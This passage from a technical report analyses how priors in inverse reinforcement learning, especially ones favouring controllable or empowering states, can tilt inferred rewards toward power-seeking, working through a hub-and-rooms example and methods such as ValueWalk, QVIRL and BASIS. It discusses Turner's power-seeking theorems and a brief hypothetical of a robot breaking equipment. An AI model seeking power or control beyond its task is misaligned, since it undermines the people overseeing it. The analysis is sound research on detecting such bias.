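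Even in the third comparison, an extra option may make no difference. In one of his examples, the first choice gives a lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for three outcomes. The second leads to a further choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second choice has more power after relabeling. But an agent prefers the second choice exactly when it prefers the second outcome to the first, which is true half the time. The extra lottery doesn't change this, because any agent that prefers it would have made the second choice anyway.

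Thorstad's more general objection to arguments from relabeling, which he calls motivational inertness, is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. He imagines someone who assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, and adding more possible crimes produces many more relabelings that favor crime. None of this suggests that the helper could easily have turned out a criminal. To draw conclusions about real agents, we would need to know how they acquire their values.

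Given this objection, the 2/3 baseline describes a learner's ignorance and is not a forecast that two-thirds of real demonstrators will go to the hub. But the objection largely doesn't apply to a controllability prior, because the prior's effect doesn't depend on how easily the demonstrator could have had other values. An engineer chose the prior's probabilities, and they affect the inference even if no relabeled demonstrator ever exists.

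### What simplicity changes

A natural alternative to treating all states alike is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to reward functions that a short computer program can produce. If only complicated reward functions led to power-seeking, this prior would make it rare.

The relabeling argument limits this hope. Take a program for a reward function that favors the closet at γ near 1. A few extra lines that swap the rewards of the closet and room A turn it into a program for a reward function that favors the hub. Different originals give different results, so no probability counts twice, and adding up all the cases gives

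P(hub optimal) ≥ 2^−(K + c) · P(closet optimal).

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the swap, and c covers the code that applies it. The hub example has only ten pairs of states, so naming the right pair takes less than 4 bits if the program already has a list of the states. In a larger environment, the description may have to include much of the environment, which could make K large.

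The bound is weak. If K + c is 10, it guarantees only that hub-favoring reward functions have at least about a thousandth of the probability of closet-favoring ones. The true ratio may be far higher, since the proof uses one swap and doesn't count any of the simple reward functions that favor the hub directly. But the argument doesn't show that a simplicity prior makes power-seeking likely.

The programming language matters too. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* describes a universal machine, one that can run any program, on which the shortest programs all produce a single chosen function. Reserving more of the short programs for this function brings its probability as close to 1 as desired. Choosing a different function can push the probability of a given event toward 0. The bound still holds, because describing the swap takes more bits when the short programs are reserved,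 but it then guarantees almost nothing.

Because of this dependence, a prior chosen only for its simplicity could favor rewards for control. If the language already contains the environment's dynamics and a routine for computing empowerment, a very short program can set each state's reward equal to its empowerment. A program that rewards only room A must identify that room, which takes more bits the more rooms there are.

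### Rewards built from features, and agents that are not optimal

In practice, most methods describe a state by a few features and make the reward a weighted sum of those features, rather than giving each state its own independent reward. Relabeling the states may then produce a reward function that no choice of weights could express, so the relevant relabelings are those of the weights.

In the hub example, features can leave the baseline unchanged, lower it or remove it. If each room and the closet has its own feature, with independent weights from one continuous distribution, the probability of favoring the hub is still 2/3 at γ near 1. If the rooms share one feature, such as warmth, and the closet has another, such as quiet, the second room adds nothing new and the probability falls to 1/2. If the only feature is size, with values of 1 and 2 in the rooms and −1 in the closet, the hub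 is favored whenever the weight is positive. There is no second weight to swap with, so the probability of favoring the hub is just the probability of a positive weight.

A feature may be computed from the dynamics, for example each state's empowerment. Including it raises the hub's expected reward before the learner has seen any behavior if the prior expects its weight to be positive, but not if the prior is symmetric around 0.

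Turner and Tadepalli state the general condition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They consider any decision procedure with adjustable parameters, such as reward weights. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if permuting its parameters can redirect it from the first set to the second. Suppose n different permutations do this, the permuted parameters are still allowed, and different permutations never produce the same parameters. Then every orbit, meaning all the settings reachable from one setting by permutation, contains at least n times as many settings that favor the second set as settings that favor the first.

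Their Pac-Man example has the same counts as the hub example. The possible outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The player chooses death in two of the six arrangements and a fruit in the other four. When death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with either fruit's makes the player choose that fruit, so n is 2.

This result covers any procedure, optimal or not, whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes, even one that picks an outcome at random. But picking a random outcome differs from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and randomly turning the steering wheel. An agent that picks one of the three final states at random goes through the hub two-thirds of the time, while one that acts at random at every step goes there half the time. The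 Boltzmann demonstrator chooses step by step. If γ is 0.9 and the rewards are uniform, its average probability of going to the hub is 1/2 at β = 0 and approaches 0.65 as β grows. The baseline therefore also depends on the demonstrator model.

Turner and Tadepalli apply their condition to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The reward is a weighted sum of the items the player holds at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key, and one that explores three more rooms can finish with a sword, or with both. If all the weights are positive and different, an agent that knows these four rooms stays in the first only if the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping those two weights then makes it leave. But DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any weights, so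 swapping them can't retarget it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and so to show stronger tendencies toward power.

Turner has argued that training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce a network that tries to maximize that reward. The reward provides the signal for updating the network, and the network may generalize in other ways. This weakens any inference from "most reward functions favor the hub" to "most trained agents will go there." A controllability prior still affects the inferred reward, because that effect arises before anyone trains a new agent. Turner's argument does apply if someone then trains a network on the inferred reward, because the network may not learn to favor the hub even if the reward function does. And if the demonstrator is itself a trained network, the inferred reward may only summarize its behavior.

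### When uncertainty makes options valuable

So far, only the observer has been uncertain about the agent's reward function. An agent that is uncertain about its own reward may have another instrumental reason to go to the hub.

Suppose the rewards are again uniform, γ is near 1, and the agent will learn its reward function on arriving at the hub or the closet. Each state is then worth its POWER, which is 2/3 for the hub and 1/2 for the closet. If the agent never learns its reward function, it has to pick a room blindly, and the hub is also worth 1/2. If it has probability p of learning the function before it picks a room, the hub is worth 1/2 + p/6. The extra p/6 is the hub's option value. It comes from being able to act on information, so having two doors isn't enough to create it.

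POWER is therefore the right measure for an agent that is about to learn what it wants. It overstates the hub's usefulness to an agent that will never find out, and to one that already knows it wants room A, since the second door is no use to that agent.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studies a game of this kind between a person and a machine. The machine doesn't know the objective until the person communicates it later, so its best strategy is to maximize its expected performance over the plausible objectives. As an example of what can go wrong otherwise, he describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. Even if the designers correct the mistake at once, the robot can no longer do well under the corrected reward because the equipment is still broken.

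Waiting for information delays reward, and discounting makes delayed reward worth less. Suppose the hub has a bench and is known to have a reward of 0, and that the agent will learn its reward function after k steps there. The hub is then worth 2/3 · γ^k on the scale where the closet is worth 1/2. Going to the hub is therefore better only if the wait is at most 2 steps at γ = 0.9, or at most 28 steps at γ = 0.99.

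Option value disappears once the agent knows its reward function. But an agent with a terminal reward for being in the hub still has a reason to stay there when it has nothing left to learn. So a learner that puts the value of keeping options open into the reward function makes a temporary reason for staying in the hub permanent. A prior based on POWER can also count the same advantage twice. It gives the hub a higher expected reward because the hub leads to two rooms, and a planner that uses this reward then adds the value of the two rooms again.

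### Counting states that may not matter

All these figures depend on what counts as a separate state. Thorstad challenges the theorems on this point with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states, each one step from every other. An agent that enters can never leave, and the states correspond to harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. Entering Dreamland is then optimal at least as often as going anywhere else, by Turner and colleagues' theorem.

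Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would tend to enter Dreamland, designers could make them harmless by offering them one. If agents would instead see that all of Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, the number of states is little help in predicting what agents will do, including whether they will avoid shutdown.

The closet with four light switches is a small Dreamland. Its 16 patterns of lights and the two rooms make 18 final states. With independent rewards and γ near 1, the hub is optimal with probability 2/18, or 1/9, instead of 2/3. If all 16 patterns must share one reward, the probability returns to 2/3. Thorstad's second option seems right here, because few demonstrators would care about one pattern of lights as much as about the difference between two rooms. But that judgment depends on knowing what demonstrators care about, which can't be derived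 from the dynamics or the theorems. Thorstad, following Gallow, concludes that arguments about power-seeking in general also need substantive assumptions about what agents want.

A less artificial change has a similar effect. Suppose the agent always has two buttons, and each state includes a record of every button it has pressed. In the closet, the buttons only extend the record. There are now as many possible futures after entering the closet as after entering the hub, with the same branching at each step. If every combination of place and record has an independent reward, going to the hub is optimal with probability 1/2, so the baseline disappears even though the rooms are unchanged.

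Dreamland is a more serious problem for a prior based on empowerment than for a neutral one. Under the neutral prior, the closet's advantage disappears when the patterns must share a reward. But the closet's empowerment is four times the hub's even when reward doesn't depend on which lights are on, so a prior that raises expected reward with empowerment gives the closet a larger bonus. An agent that stays in the closet collects that bonus at every step, while an agent that goes to a room collects the hub's bonus only once. If a demonstrator stayed in the closet, the prior would favor the explanation that the demonstrator liked the switches, even if it never touched them.

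## How a prior can tilt the inferred reward

When a demonstrator reaches room A through the hub, the learner has to divide the credit between the two states. Adding numbers to the hub example shows how a controllability prior changes that division. The calculations below are original to this report.

Bayes' rule allows a prior to depend on the environment. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) write the prior as ξ(ρ | ν), the probability of a reward function ρ given the environment ν. The transition probabilities cancel out of their posterior, so the dynamics affect it only through the Q-values in the likelihood and any dependence on ν that the designer builds into the prior.

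### Dividing the credit

Suppose an episode lasts two steps after the start, without discounting. An agent that goes through the hub to room A collects R(H) + R(A), and one that goes to the closet collects 2R(C). A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 goes to the hub 95% of the time and, once there, picks room A 73% of the time. With enough demonstrations, the learner can work out both gaps in value exactly:

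R(H) + R(A) − 2R(C) = 3

R(A) − R(B) = 1

These are two equations for four unknown rewards. One solution gives room A a reward of 1, the closet −1, and the hub and room B 0. Suppose these are the true rewards, so the demonstrator likes room A, dislikes the closet and doesn't care about the hub.

Take a neutral prior first, with an independent normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1 for each reward. The posterior mean is then the solution with the smallest sum of squared rewards. Such a solution must combine the coefficients of the two equations, so for some numbers a and b,

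R(H) = a, R(A) = a + b, R(B) = −b, R(C) = −2a.

Substituting these into the equations gives 6a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 1, so a = 5/11 and b = 3/11. The learner estimates a reward of 5/11 for the hub and 8/11 for room A. Because the posterior is normal, its mean is also the most probable reward function, so using either one gives the same estimates.

Even under the neutral prior, the hub gets some undeserved credit. The learner can't determine how much each state contributed to the gap of 3, so it spreads the credit over all of them. If the gap between the hub route and the closet were more than six times the gap between the rooms, the hub would rank above room A under the neutral prior. A controllability prior's bias is the credit it gives the hub beyond what the neutral prior gives.

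A preference for simple explanations wouldn't identify the true reward function either. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, select from the reward functions that fit by picking the one that changes least often over time, or that needs the fewest features. A similar rule for the hub example might pick the solution with the fewest nonzero rewards. Five solutions have just two, including the true reward function and one that gives the hub a reward of 2 and room A a reward of 1.

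Now let the prior expect a reward of h at the hub and 0 elsewhere, with the same variances. The same method gives

R(H) = (5 + 9h)/11 and R(A) = (8 − h)/11.

The hub overtakes room A once h exceeds 0.3.

| | Hub H | Room A | Room B | Closet C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Estimate with h = 0 | 0.45 | 0.73 | −0.27 | −0.91 |
| Estimate with h = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.80 |
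| Estimate with h = 1 | 1.27 | 0.64 | −0.36 | −0.55 |

Every row satisfies both equations. A Boltzmann agent with any of these reward functions would go to the hub 95% of the time and choose room A 73% of the time, so testing it in the training environment would not reveal an error in the inferred reward.

The value of h changes the agent's behavior once the hub has a bench where the agent can spend the second step. The demonstrator would go on to room A and collect 1, and so would an agent that maximizes the estimated reward with h = 0. With h = 1, the agent would stay on the bench, where the demonstrator's true reward is 0. In a longer episode, it would miss out on another 1 at every additional step.

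A full posterior shows how uncertain this is. The difference R(H) − R(A) has a standard deviation of 1.21, so the probability that the hub is better than room A is 41% with h = 0 and 70% with h = 1. But an agent that maximizes expected reward acts on the means, so it still switches to the bench at h = 0.3.

The problem is worse if the learner uses only which action the demonstrator prefers, not how strongly. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, also start from a normal prior with chosen means and covariances, but they assume that every observed action is optimal. The evidence then consists of inequalities. In the hub example, these are that the hub route is worth at least as much as the closet, and room A at least as much as room B. Their method returns the most probable reward function that satisfies the inequalities.

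A prior mean of h on the hub and 0 elsewhere already satisfies the inequalities, so the method returns it unchanged, or with a tiny preference for room A if they are strict. For any positive h, however small, the method therefore infers that the demonstrator values the hub and almost nothing else.

### Why more demonstrations don't help

Adding 1 to the hub's reward and subtracting 1 from both rooms' rewards changes neither equation. This is the unidentified direction again, except that the trade is now one for one, because the agent spends a single step in the room instead of staying forever. (Adding the same number to all four rewards also changes neither equation, but that is harmless.)

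Statisticians have studied the general problem outside IRL. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian can always analyze a model whose parameters the data don't determine, provided the prior is a proper probability distribution, but that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) divides the parameters into an identified part, φ, and the rest, λ. Data can change beliefs about φ, but the distribution of λ given φ stays the same as in the prior.

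This explains the factor of 9/11 in front of h in the hub example. If the designer raises the hub's prior mean by 1, its posterior mean rises by 9/11, even though the evidence is already exact.

Making the prior vaguer doesn't remove the tilt. If all four variances were 100 instead of 1, the posterior means would be the same, and the hub would still overtake room A at h = 0.3. Larger variances represent the learner's uncertainty more accurately, but only the ratios between the variances affect its best estimate.

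Choosing h by how well the prior predicts the demonstrations doesn't help either. The best-fitting value is 2.5, and with it the learner estimates rewards of 2.5 for the hub and 0.5 for room A. A high expected reward at the hub makes the demonstrator's strong preference for going there less surprising, so a designer who tuned the prior this way would strengthen the bias and could cite the better fit as support.

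A prior can also tilt the estimate without changing how well the model fits the data. Suppose the prior's mean is t at the hub, −t in both rooms and 0 in the closet. The prior then predicts the same behavior for every t, but the posterior mean is 5/11 + t for the hub and 8/11 − t for room A, so the hub overtakes room A at t = 0.14. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* recommends considering such perturbations, which leave the probability of the data unchanged, and choosing the estimate that performs best in the worst case among them. Here, a designer could at least check whether the decision to stay on the bench changes within a plausible range of t.

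Limits on the rewards can give the learner some indirect information. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* notes that the identified part may restrict the range of the unidentified part. Suppose the learner knows that every reward is between −1 and 1. The closet's reward is then at least −1, so R(H) + R(A) is at least 1, and since R(A) is at most 1, R(H) can't be negative. This rules out a demonstrator that dislikes the hub. But if the demonstrator is indifferent to the hub, a learner that averages over the remaining solutions will still overestimate R(H), because the true value of 0 is now the lowest possible.

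*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with the same sort of trade. Its method learned from 50 steps of demonstrations in a nine-square grid, where the demonstrator avoided a dangerous square and ended at a goal with a reward of 10. Each square's reward had a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The posterior concentrated near the true reward for most squares, but for the goal it covered both positive and mildly negative values, because a demonstrator may head for an exit to escape squares it dislikes. The goal's reward could be negative only if other squares' rewards were negative too.

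### A higher expected reward for control

h can come from any measure of control. If the prior mean is one-step empowerment times a scale factor, that factor is h. For each of four measures, the table gives the scale factor at which the hub overtakes room A.

| Prior mean proportional to | Hub H | Each room | Closet C | Hub overtakes A at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of other states within reach | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
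| One-step empowerment, in bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Expected visits by a random agent over two steps | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| POWER, with uniform rewards | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The threshold for POWER is high because only differences between states matter. A prior mean of 0.5 in every state raises all four estimates by 0.5, so the hub's only advantage is an extra 1/6 per unit of scale.

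Let λ be the scale factor. With visit counts, the estimates are (5 + 8λ)/11 for the hub and (8 + 4λ)/11 for room A, so the hub's estimate is higher when λ is above 0.75. This prior assigns the highest expected reward to the closet, but the closet's estimate at λ = 1 is only −0.36, because the demonstrator avoided it, which is evidence that its reward is low. The demonstrations contain no similar evidence to correct the higher reward that the prior assigns to the hub than to the rooms.

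The tilt from visit counts also depends on episode length. With visits counted over three steps, the prior favors neither the hub nor the rooms. Over four steps, it shifts credit from the hub to room A. So a designer who uses visit counts may get a bias toward or against control, depending on a setting unrelated to the demonstrator's preferences.

### A wider range of rewards for control

A controllability prior can leave every expected reward at 0 and still tilt the estimate. Suppose the prior has a variance of v for the hub's reward and 1 for the others. In other words, the learner believes that control may matter a lot to the demonstrator but doesn't know whether the demonstrator likes it. The posterior means are now

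R(H) = 5v/(2v + 9) and R(A) = (v + 7)/(2v + 9).

The hub overtakes room A once v exceeds 1.75. As v grows without limit, the estimates approach 2.5 and 0.5, the same values the best-fitting h produced. The learner must account for the gap of 3, and it makes most of the adjustment where the prior constrains the estimates least.

Such a prior can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the reward is a weight times the state's empowerment, plus an independent standard normal term for each state. If the weight has mean 0 and variance τ², the hub's reward has variance 1 + τ². The hub then overtakes room A when τ is above 0.87. A control feature can therefore tilt the inferred reward toward the hub even when its weight is symmetric around zero.

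The two kinds of prior differ most when the demonstrator avoids the hub. Suppose the gap at the start is −3 instead of 3, so the demonstrator usually goes to the closet, but on its rare visits to the hub it still prefers room A by 1. The estimated rewards for the hub are:

| Prior for the hub's reward | Demonstrator goes to the hub | Demonstrator avoids the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.45 | −0.64 |
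| Mean 1, variance 1 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| Mean 0, variance 4 | 1.18 | −1.65 |

A higher mean raises the hub's estimate whatever the demonstrator does, so the learner infers that even this demonstrator slightly likes the hub. A higher variance amplifies whatever the behavior suggests, so the learner infers that demonstrators that pass through the hub love control and that those that avoid it hate control. If a method's errors go in both directions, checking only its average error could miss them.

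### A neutral prior on values

Some methods work with Q-values instead of rewards, and a prior that is neutral about one isn't neutral about the other. When the reward depends on the state and action, the Bellman equation gives

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

Suppose a designer gives every Q-value an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. A single Q-value then averages 0, but the larger of two averages 0.56. The step into the hub, where the agent has two actions, therefore has an expected reward of −0.56γ, while the step into the closet, where it has only one, has an expected reward of 0. If the hub had three actions, the expected reward of entering it would be −0.85γ, and with ten it would be −1.54γ.

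This prior is biased against control. Under it, going to the hub is no more valuable on average than going to the closet, even though an agent in the hub can pick the better of two rooms. That is possible only if entering the hub usually carries a penalty that cancels the benefit of the choice.

The lean doesn't guarantee a low estimate for the hub once the learner has seen behavior. In the two-step example, this prior splits each gap evenly around zero. Going to the hub is worth 1.5 and going to the closet −1.5, while room A is worth 0.5 and room B −0.5. The reward for being in the hub is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, twice that of room A, and an agent with these estimates would stay on the bench. If the hub had only one door, the same calculation would give it a reward of 1.5, so the second door lowers the estimate. But the prior treats the value of going to the hub as independent of the value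 of room A, so learning that the hub route is valuable doesn't raise the learner's estimate for the room.

A prior that is flat in the strict sense, with the same density for every possible set of Q-values, has no such lean. ValueWalk, the method of Bajgar and colleagues (2024), uses the formula that converts a reward prior p_R into a prior on Q-values:

p_Q(Q) = p_R((I − γP)Q) · det(I − γP).

P contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy that Q makes optimal, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant accounts for how much the conversion stretches or compresses a region of possible rewards. In the infinite version of the hub example, the determinant equals (1 − γ)³ whichever room is better, because only the two rooms and the closet lead back to themselves. Since this factor is constant, a flat density on Q-values is also a flat density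 on rewards.

In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) compare a flat prior on reward parameters with a flat prior on value parameters. Placing the prior on values lets them avoid computing values from rewards, which is useful because their learner doesn't know the dynamics. In both cases they look for the most probable parameters.

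With a flat prior, if every Q-value had its own parameter, all points along the unidentified direction would be equally probable, and the answer would depend on where the optimizer started. Starting from zero, it would reach the same even split that the normal prior gives, because each update leaves the sum of a state's Q-values unchanged. A flat prior can therefore give the hub a reward of 1 here even though it doesn't favor that answer over any other point along that direction.

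### Priors on rewards and priors on policies

A method can work with Q-values and still put the prior on rewards. ValueWalk proposes Q-values, computes the corresponding rewards, and applies the prior to those rewards. This is faster because finding the Q-values for a given reward function means solving a planning problem, while the reverse calculation is simple. On a grid of 144 squares, ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds per effective posterior sample, compared with 246 seconds for Ramachandran and Amir's original method. The two methods produced matching posteriors on the nine-square grid. Leaving out the determinant gave similar ValueWalk samples in practice.

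*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with a neural network, which makes it practical for larger problems, including Atari games. The method, QVIRL, fits a normal distribution to the Q-values and penalizes the difference between the implied rewards and the reward prior. To convert Q-values to rewards, it must estimate the average of the largest of several uncertain values. Its main version uses a standard approximation that includes the 0.56 when there are two actions.

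A simpler version of QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues recommend as a starting point for reimplementing it, estimates the next state's value from the action with the highest average value and ignores the chance that another action is better. This underestimates the next state's value, so the method overestimates the reward for getting there. In a nine-square grid, they found this error in only two squares, where the best next action was uncertain.

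This error favors control. If two doors lead to equally promising rooms and the learner's uncertainty about each has a standard deviation of 1, the simple version overestimates the reward for entering the hub by 0.56γ. The error disappears when the demonstrations show which room is better, as they do in the hub example. It would persist for choices the demonstrator never faced, where the learner also depends most on its prior.

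In tests on 100 random grids, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. The true rewards came from the same normal distribution that served as the prior, with a mean of −1 everywhere, so the tests show that QVIRL computes the posterior well when the prior is right. They don't show how it would perform with a tilted prior, where an equally accurate calculation would reproduce the tilt.

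An accurate posterior still helps a cautious agent. QVIRL can choose a policy by its average result in the worst 10% of cases instead of all cases. In the two-step example, the hub's reward is more uncertain than room A's (a standard deviation of 0.90 compared with 0.67). An agent at the hub that judged the last step this way would stay on the bench only if h were above 0.74, instead of 0.3, so caution gives some protection against a moderate tilt but not against a large one.

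Another approach, used by one of the models in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), puts one prior on policies and a second on how close to optimal the demonstrator's policy is. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider this more natural than assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator, whose formula they call hard to justify. The learner first infers the policy from the demonstrations. For each possible policy π and shortfall ε, it then considers the set of reward functions under which π loses less than ε compared with the best policy, whatever the starting state.

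A designer could use such a prior to remove the baseline tendency toward the hub, for example by giving policies that go to the hub the same total probability as those that go to the closet. This would not settle how to divide credit between the hub and room A. Moving along the unidentified direction changes no policy's loss, so if one reward function is in the set for a given π and ε, all the others on its line are too, as long as the model allows them. To choose among them, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf need a measure on reward functions that weights each part of the set. This measure can be arbitrary, and they describe it as an unnormalized prior on rewards. If it gives more weight to reward functions that reward control, the learner will favor them here too.

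## Published methods that bring the dynamics into reward inference

Few published methods explicitly include a controllability prior. The dynamics usually enter indirectly, through the features that describe each state or through an empowerment term in the training objective. Either can affect how a learner divides credit between the hub and room A. The papers below don't examine that division, so the calculations on the hub example are this report's own.

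### Rewards as weights on features

Most methods make the reward a weighted sum of a state's features, R(s) = φ(s) · w, where φ(s) is the list of the state's d features and w is the list of weights. Inferring the reward then means inferring w.

Successor features extend this idea to values. They are the discounted totals of each feature that an agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy:

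ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + ...], so that Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

With one feature per state, successor features are the visit distributions described earlier. In the two-step hub example, going to room A has successor features of 1 for the hub, 1 for room A and 0 for every other state. Multiplying each by its state's reward and summing gives R(H) + R(A). For a fixed policy, the dynamics affect only ψ and preferences affect only w, so a learner that has ψ can evaluate the policy under a new reward without planning again.

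Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, make the prior on the weights explicit. A behavioral foundation model is a network that learns, without any reward, a near-optimal policy for every possible weight vector. To find the right weights for a new task, Rupf and colleagues' agent acts, observes rewards, and fits the weights by least squares with a penalty on large values. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ for each weight. Under this prior, the rewards satisfy

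E[R(s)] = 0, Var[R(s)] = |φ(s)|²/λ, Cov[R(s), R(s′)] = φ(s) · φ(s′)/λ.

The prior gives every state the same expected reward, but a state with a longer feature vector has a higher reward variance. With one feature of length 1 per state and λ = 1, this is the neutral prior of the previous section. Doubling the length of the hub's feature would raise the variance of its reward to 4, well above the 1.75 at which the hub overtook room A.

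The prior also gives zero probability to every reward function that isn't a weighted sum of the features. Observing more rewards can't change that, although it can correct a badly chosen variance. Rupf and colleagues prove that their agent's total shortfall over n episodes grows only in proportion to d√n, up to logarithmic factors, but the proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, apart from random noise.

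### Which rewards the features leave out

Forward-backward representations learn the features and their long-run totals together. The model assigns d numbers to each state as a destination, B(s′), and d numbers to each starting point and policy, F(s, a, z), where z is the weight vector that selects the policy. It adjusts both until

F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′) ≈ M(s′ | s, a, z).

M is the expected discounted number of visits to s′, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. If d is small, the model can only approximate the visit counts, so two states get similar features when the same trajectories pass through them.

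Suppose such a model has three features per state and uses them to represent the three journeys from the start in the two-step example. If the data cover the states evenly, the hub's features are (1, 1, 0), because the journeys to room A and room B each visit it once. Room A's features are (1, 0, 0), room B's are (0, 1, 0), and the closet's are (0, 0, 2). Every reward that is a linear combination of these features then satisfies R(H) = R(A) + R(B).

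Laplacian features describe a state by its position on the map. The graph Laplacian is a matrix with each state's number of neighbors on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of neighbors. Its eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues are the patterns that change least between neighboring states, and a method keeps the first few. For the two-way version of the hub example, the first pattern is constant. The second is 1 at each room, 0.48 at the hub, −0.81 at the start and −1.68 at the closet. The third is 1 at room A, −1 at room B and 0 elsewhere. With only these three features, the hub's reward is always 81% of the way from the closet's reward to the rooms' average reward.

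The table shows how two simple reward functions change when a learner replaces each with the closest one in the span, weighting errors in all states equally.

| | Hub H | Each room | Closet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True reward: likes both rooms** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Closest reward with journey features | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Closest reward with Laplacian features | 0.57 | 0.75 | −0.19 |
| **True reward: likes only the hub** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
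| Closest reward with journey features | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Closest reward with Laplacian features | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The journey features can't distinguish a demonstrator that likes the hub from one that likes both rooms, and they represent both with a compromise that makes the hub the best state. The Laplacian features make the rooms the best states in both cases. Both sets of features come from the dynamics, but even with a symmetric prior on the weights, the journey features favor a liking for control and the Laplacian features almost rule it out.

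The second result has a simple geometric cause. If a state's features are a weighted average of other states' features, then its reward is the same average of their rewards, so it can never be the single best state. Well-connected states tend to lie in the middle of a map, and features that preserve distances keep them there. HILP, a method that several of the papers below use, chooses features so that the distance between two states' features reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other. The hub is one step from each room and the rooms are two steps apart. If the features reproduced those three distances exactly, the hub would lie halfway between the rooms, and its reward would always be the average of theirs. (No set of features can reproduce all the distances in this example at once, so a real model would have to compromise.)

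Restricting the span of the features can also improve the estimate. In the two-step example, the demonstrator's true reward for room A is 1 higher than for the hub, but the estimated difference under the neutral prior was only 0.27. A learner restricted to the three Laplacian features would estimate 0.77 from the same demonstrations, because the unidentified direction lies outside their span. A full set of five features can represent every reward function, so the estimate in that direction would again depend on the prior on the weights.

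### BASIS: features from earlier tasks

In the examples so far, the features came from the dynamics alone. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) instead learns features from experience with other tasks. Its method, BASIS, first lets an agent practice several tasks that share the same dynamics but have different, known rewards. It trains the features φ, the successor features ψ, and a weight vector w for each task. One loss compares φ · w with the reward the agent received. Another makes ψ consistent over time by comparing ψ(s, a) with φ(s, a) + γψ(s′, a′). A third makes ψ · w satisfy the Bellman equation for an agent that acts partly at random.

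The method then learns from demonstrations of a new task, without reward data. It adjusts ψ and a new weight vector w to maximize the probability of the demonstrated actions under the Boltzmann model, with ψ · w as the Q-values. During this step, the consistency loss keeps ψ consistent with φ, which stays fixed. The new weights w start at the average of the weights from the practice tasks.

BASIS is therefore only partly a controllability prior. The consistency loss, which contains the dynamics, doesn't update φ, so the dynamics can influence the reward features only through the early network layers that φ and ψ share. The practice tasks' rewards are the main influence on φ, so the choice of tasks can tilt the mean. If these tasks rewarded only reaching room A, room B or the closet, and the features captured nothing else, the hub's reward would be 0 whatever the demonstrator did. If one task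 rewarded being somewhere with two exits, the average weights would give the hub a positive reward from the start. The demonstrations don't move the weights along an unidentified direction, so much of that initial reward could remain.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested BASIS in a grid where an agent picks colored fruit and in two driving simulators, a highway and a roundabout. In the fruit grid, each of the three practice tasks rewarded one color. The demonstrator had a mixed preference the agent had never practiced, 80% for red, 20% for orange and none for green. The features had 64 dimensions but were fit to only three reward functions in the grid and ten on the highway, so the reward loss left many feature directions unconstrained.

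The tests measured how much less true reward the learned policy earned than the demonstrator's, and the squared error of the inferred reward. In the fruit grid, where the demonstrator earned 40, BASIS fell short by 15 after 10,000 demonstrations. It beat the other methods' final results with less than a third as many demonstrations. Its reward error after 100 demonstrations was lower than theirs after 1,000, and on the highway it beat them with a single demonstration. Abdulhai and colleagues report that, overall, BASIS inferred rewards up to ten times more accurately than a comparison method trained on IRL problems. The learned highway driver stayed in the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn, an imitation method.

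The squared error of the reward is the closest result in these papers to a test for the bias, because it compares the inferred reward with the true one. But it is averaged over observed states, so it doesn't show whether the errors favor well-connected states. The demonstrated preferences also concerned only fruit colors, lanes, speeds and distances, and the practice tasks had already covered the fruit colors directly. Abdulhai and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it needs relevant practice tasks.

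### Behavioral foundation models

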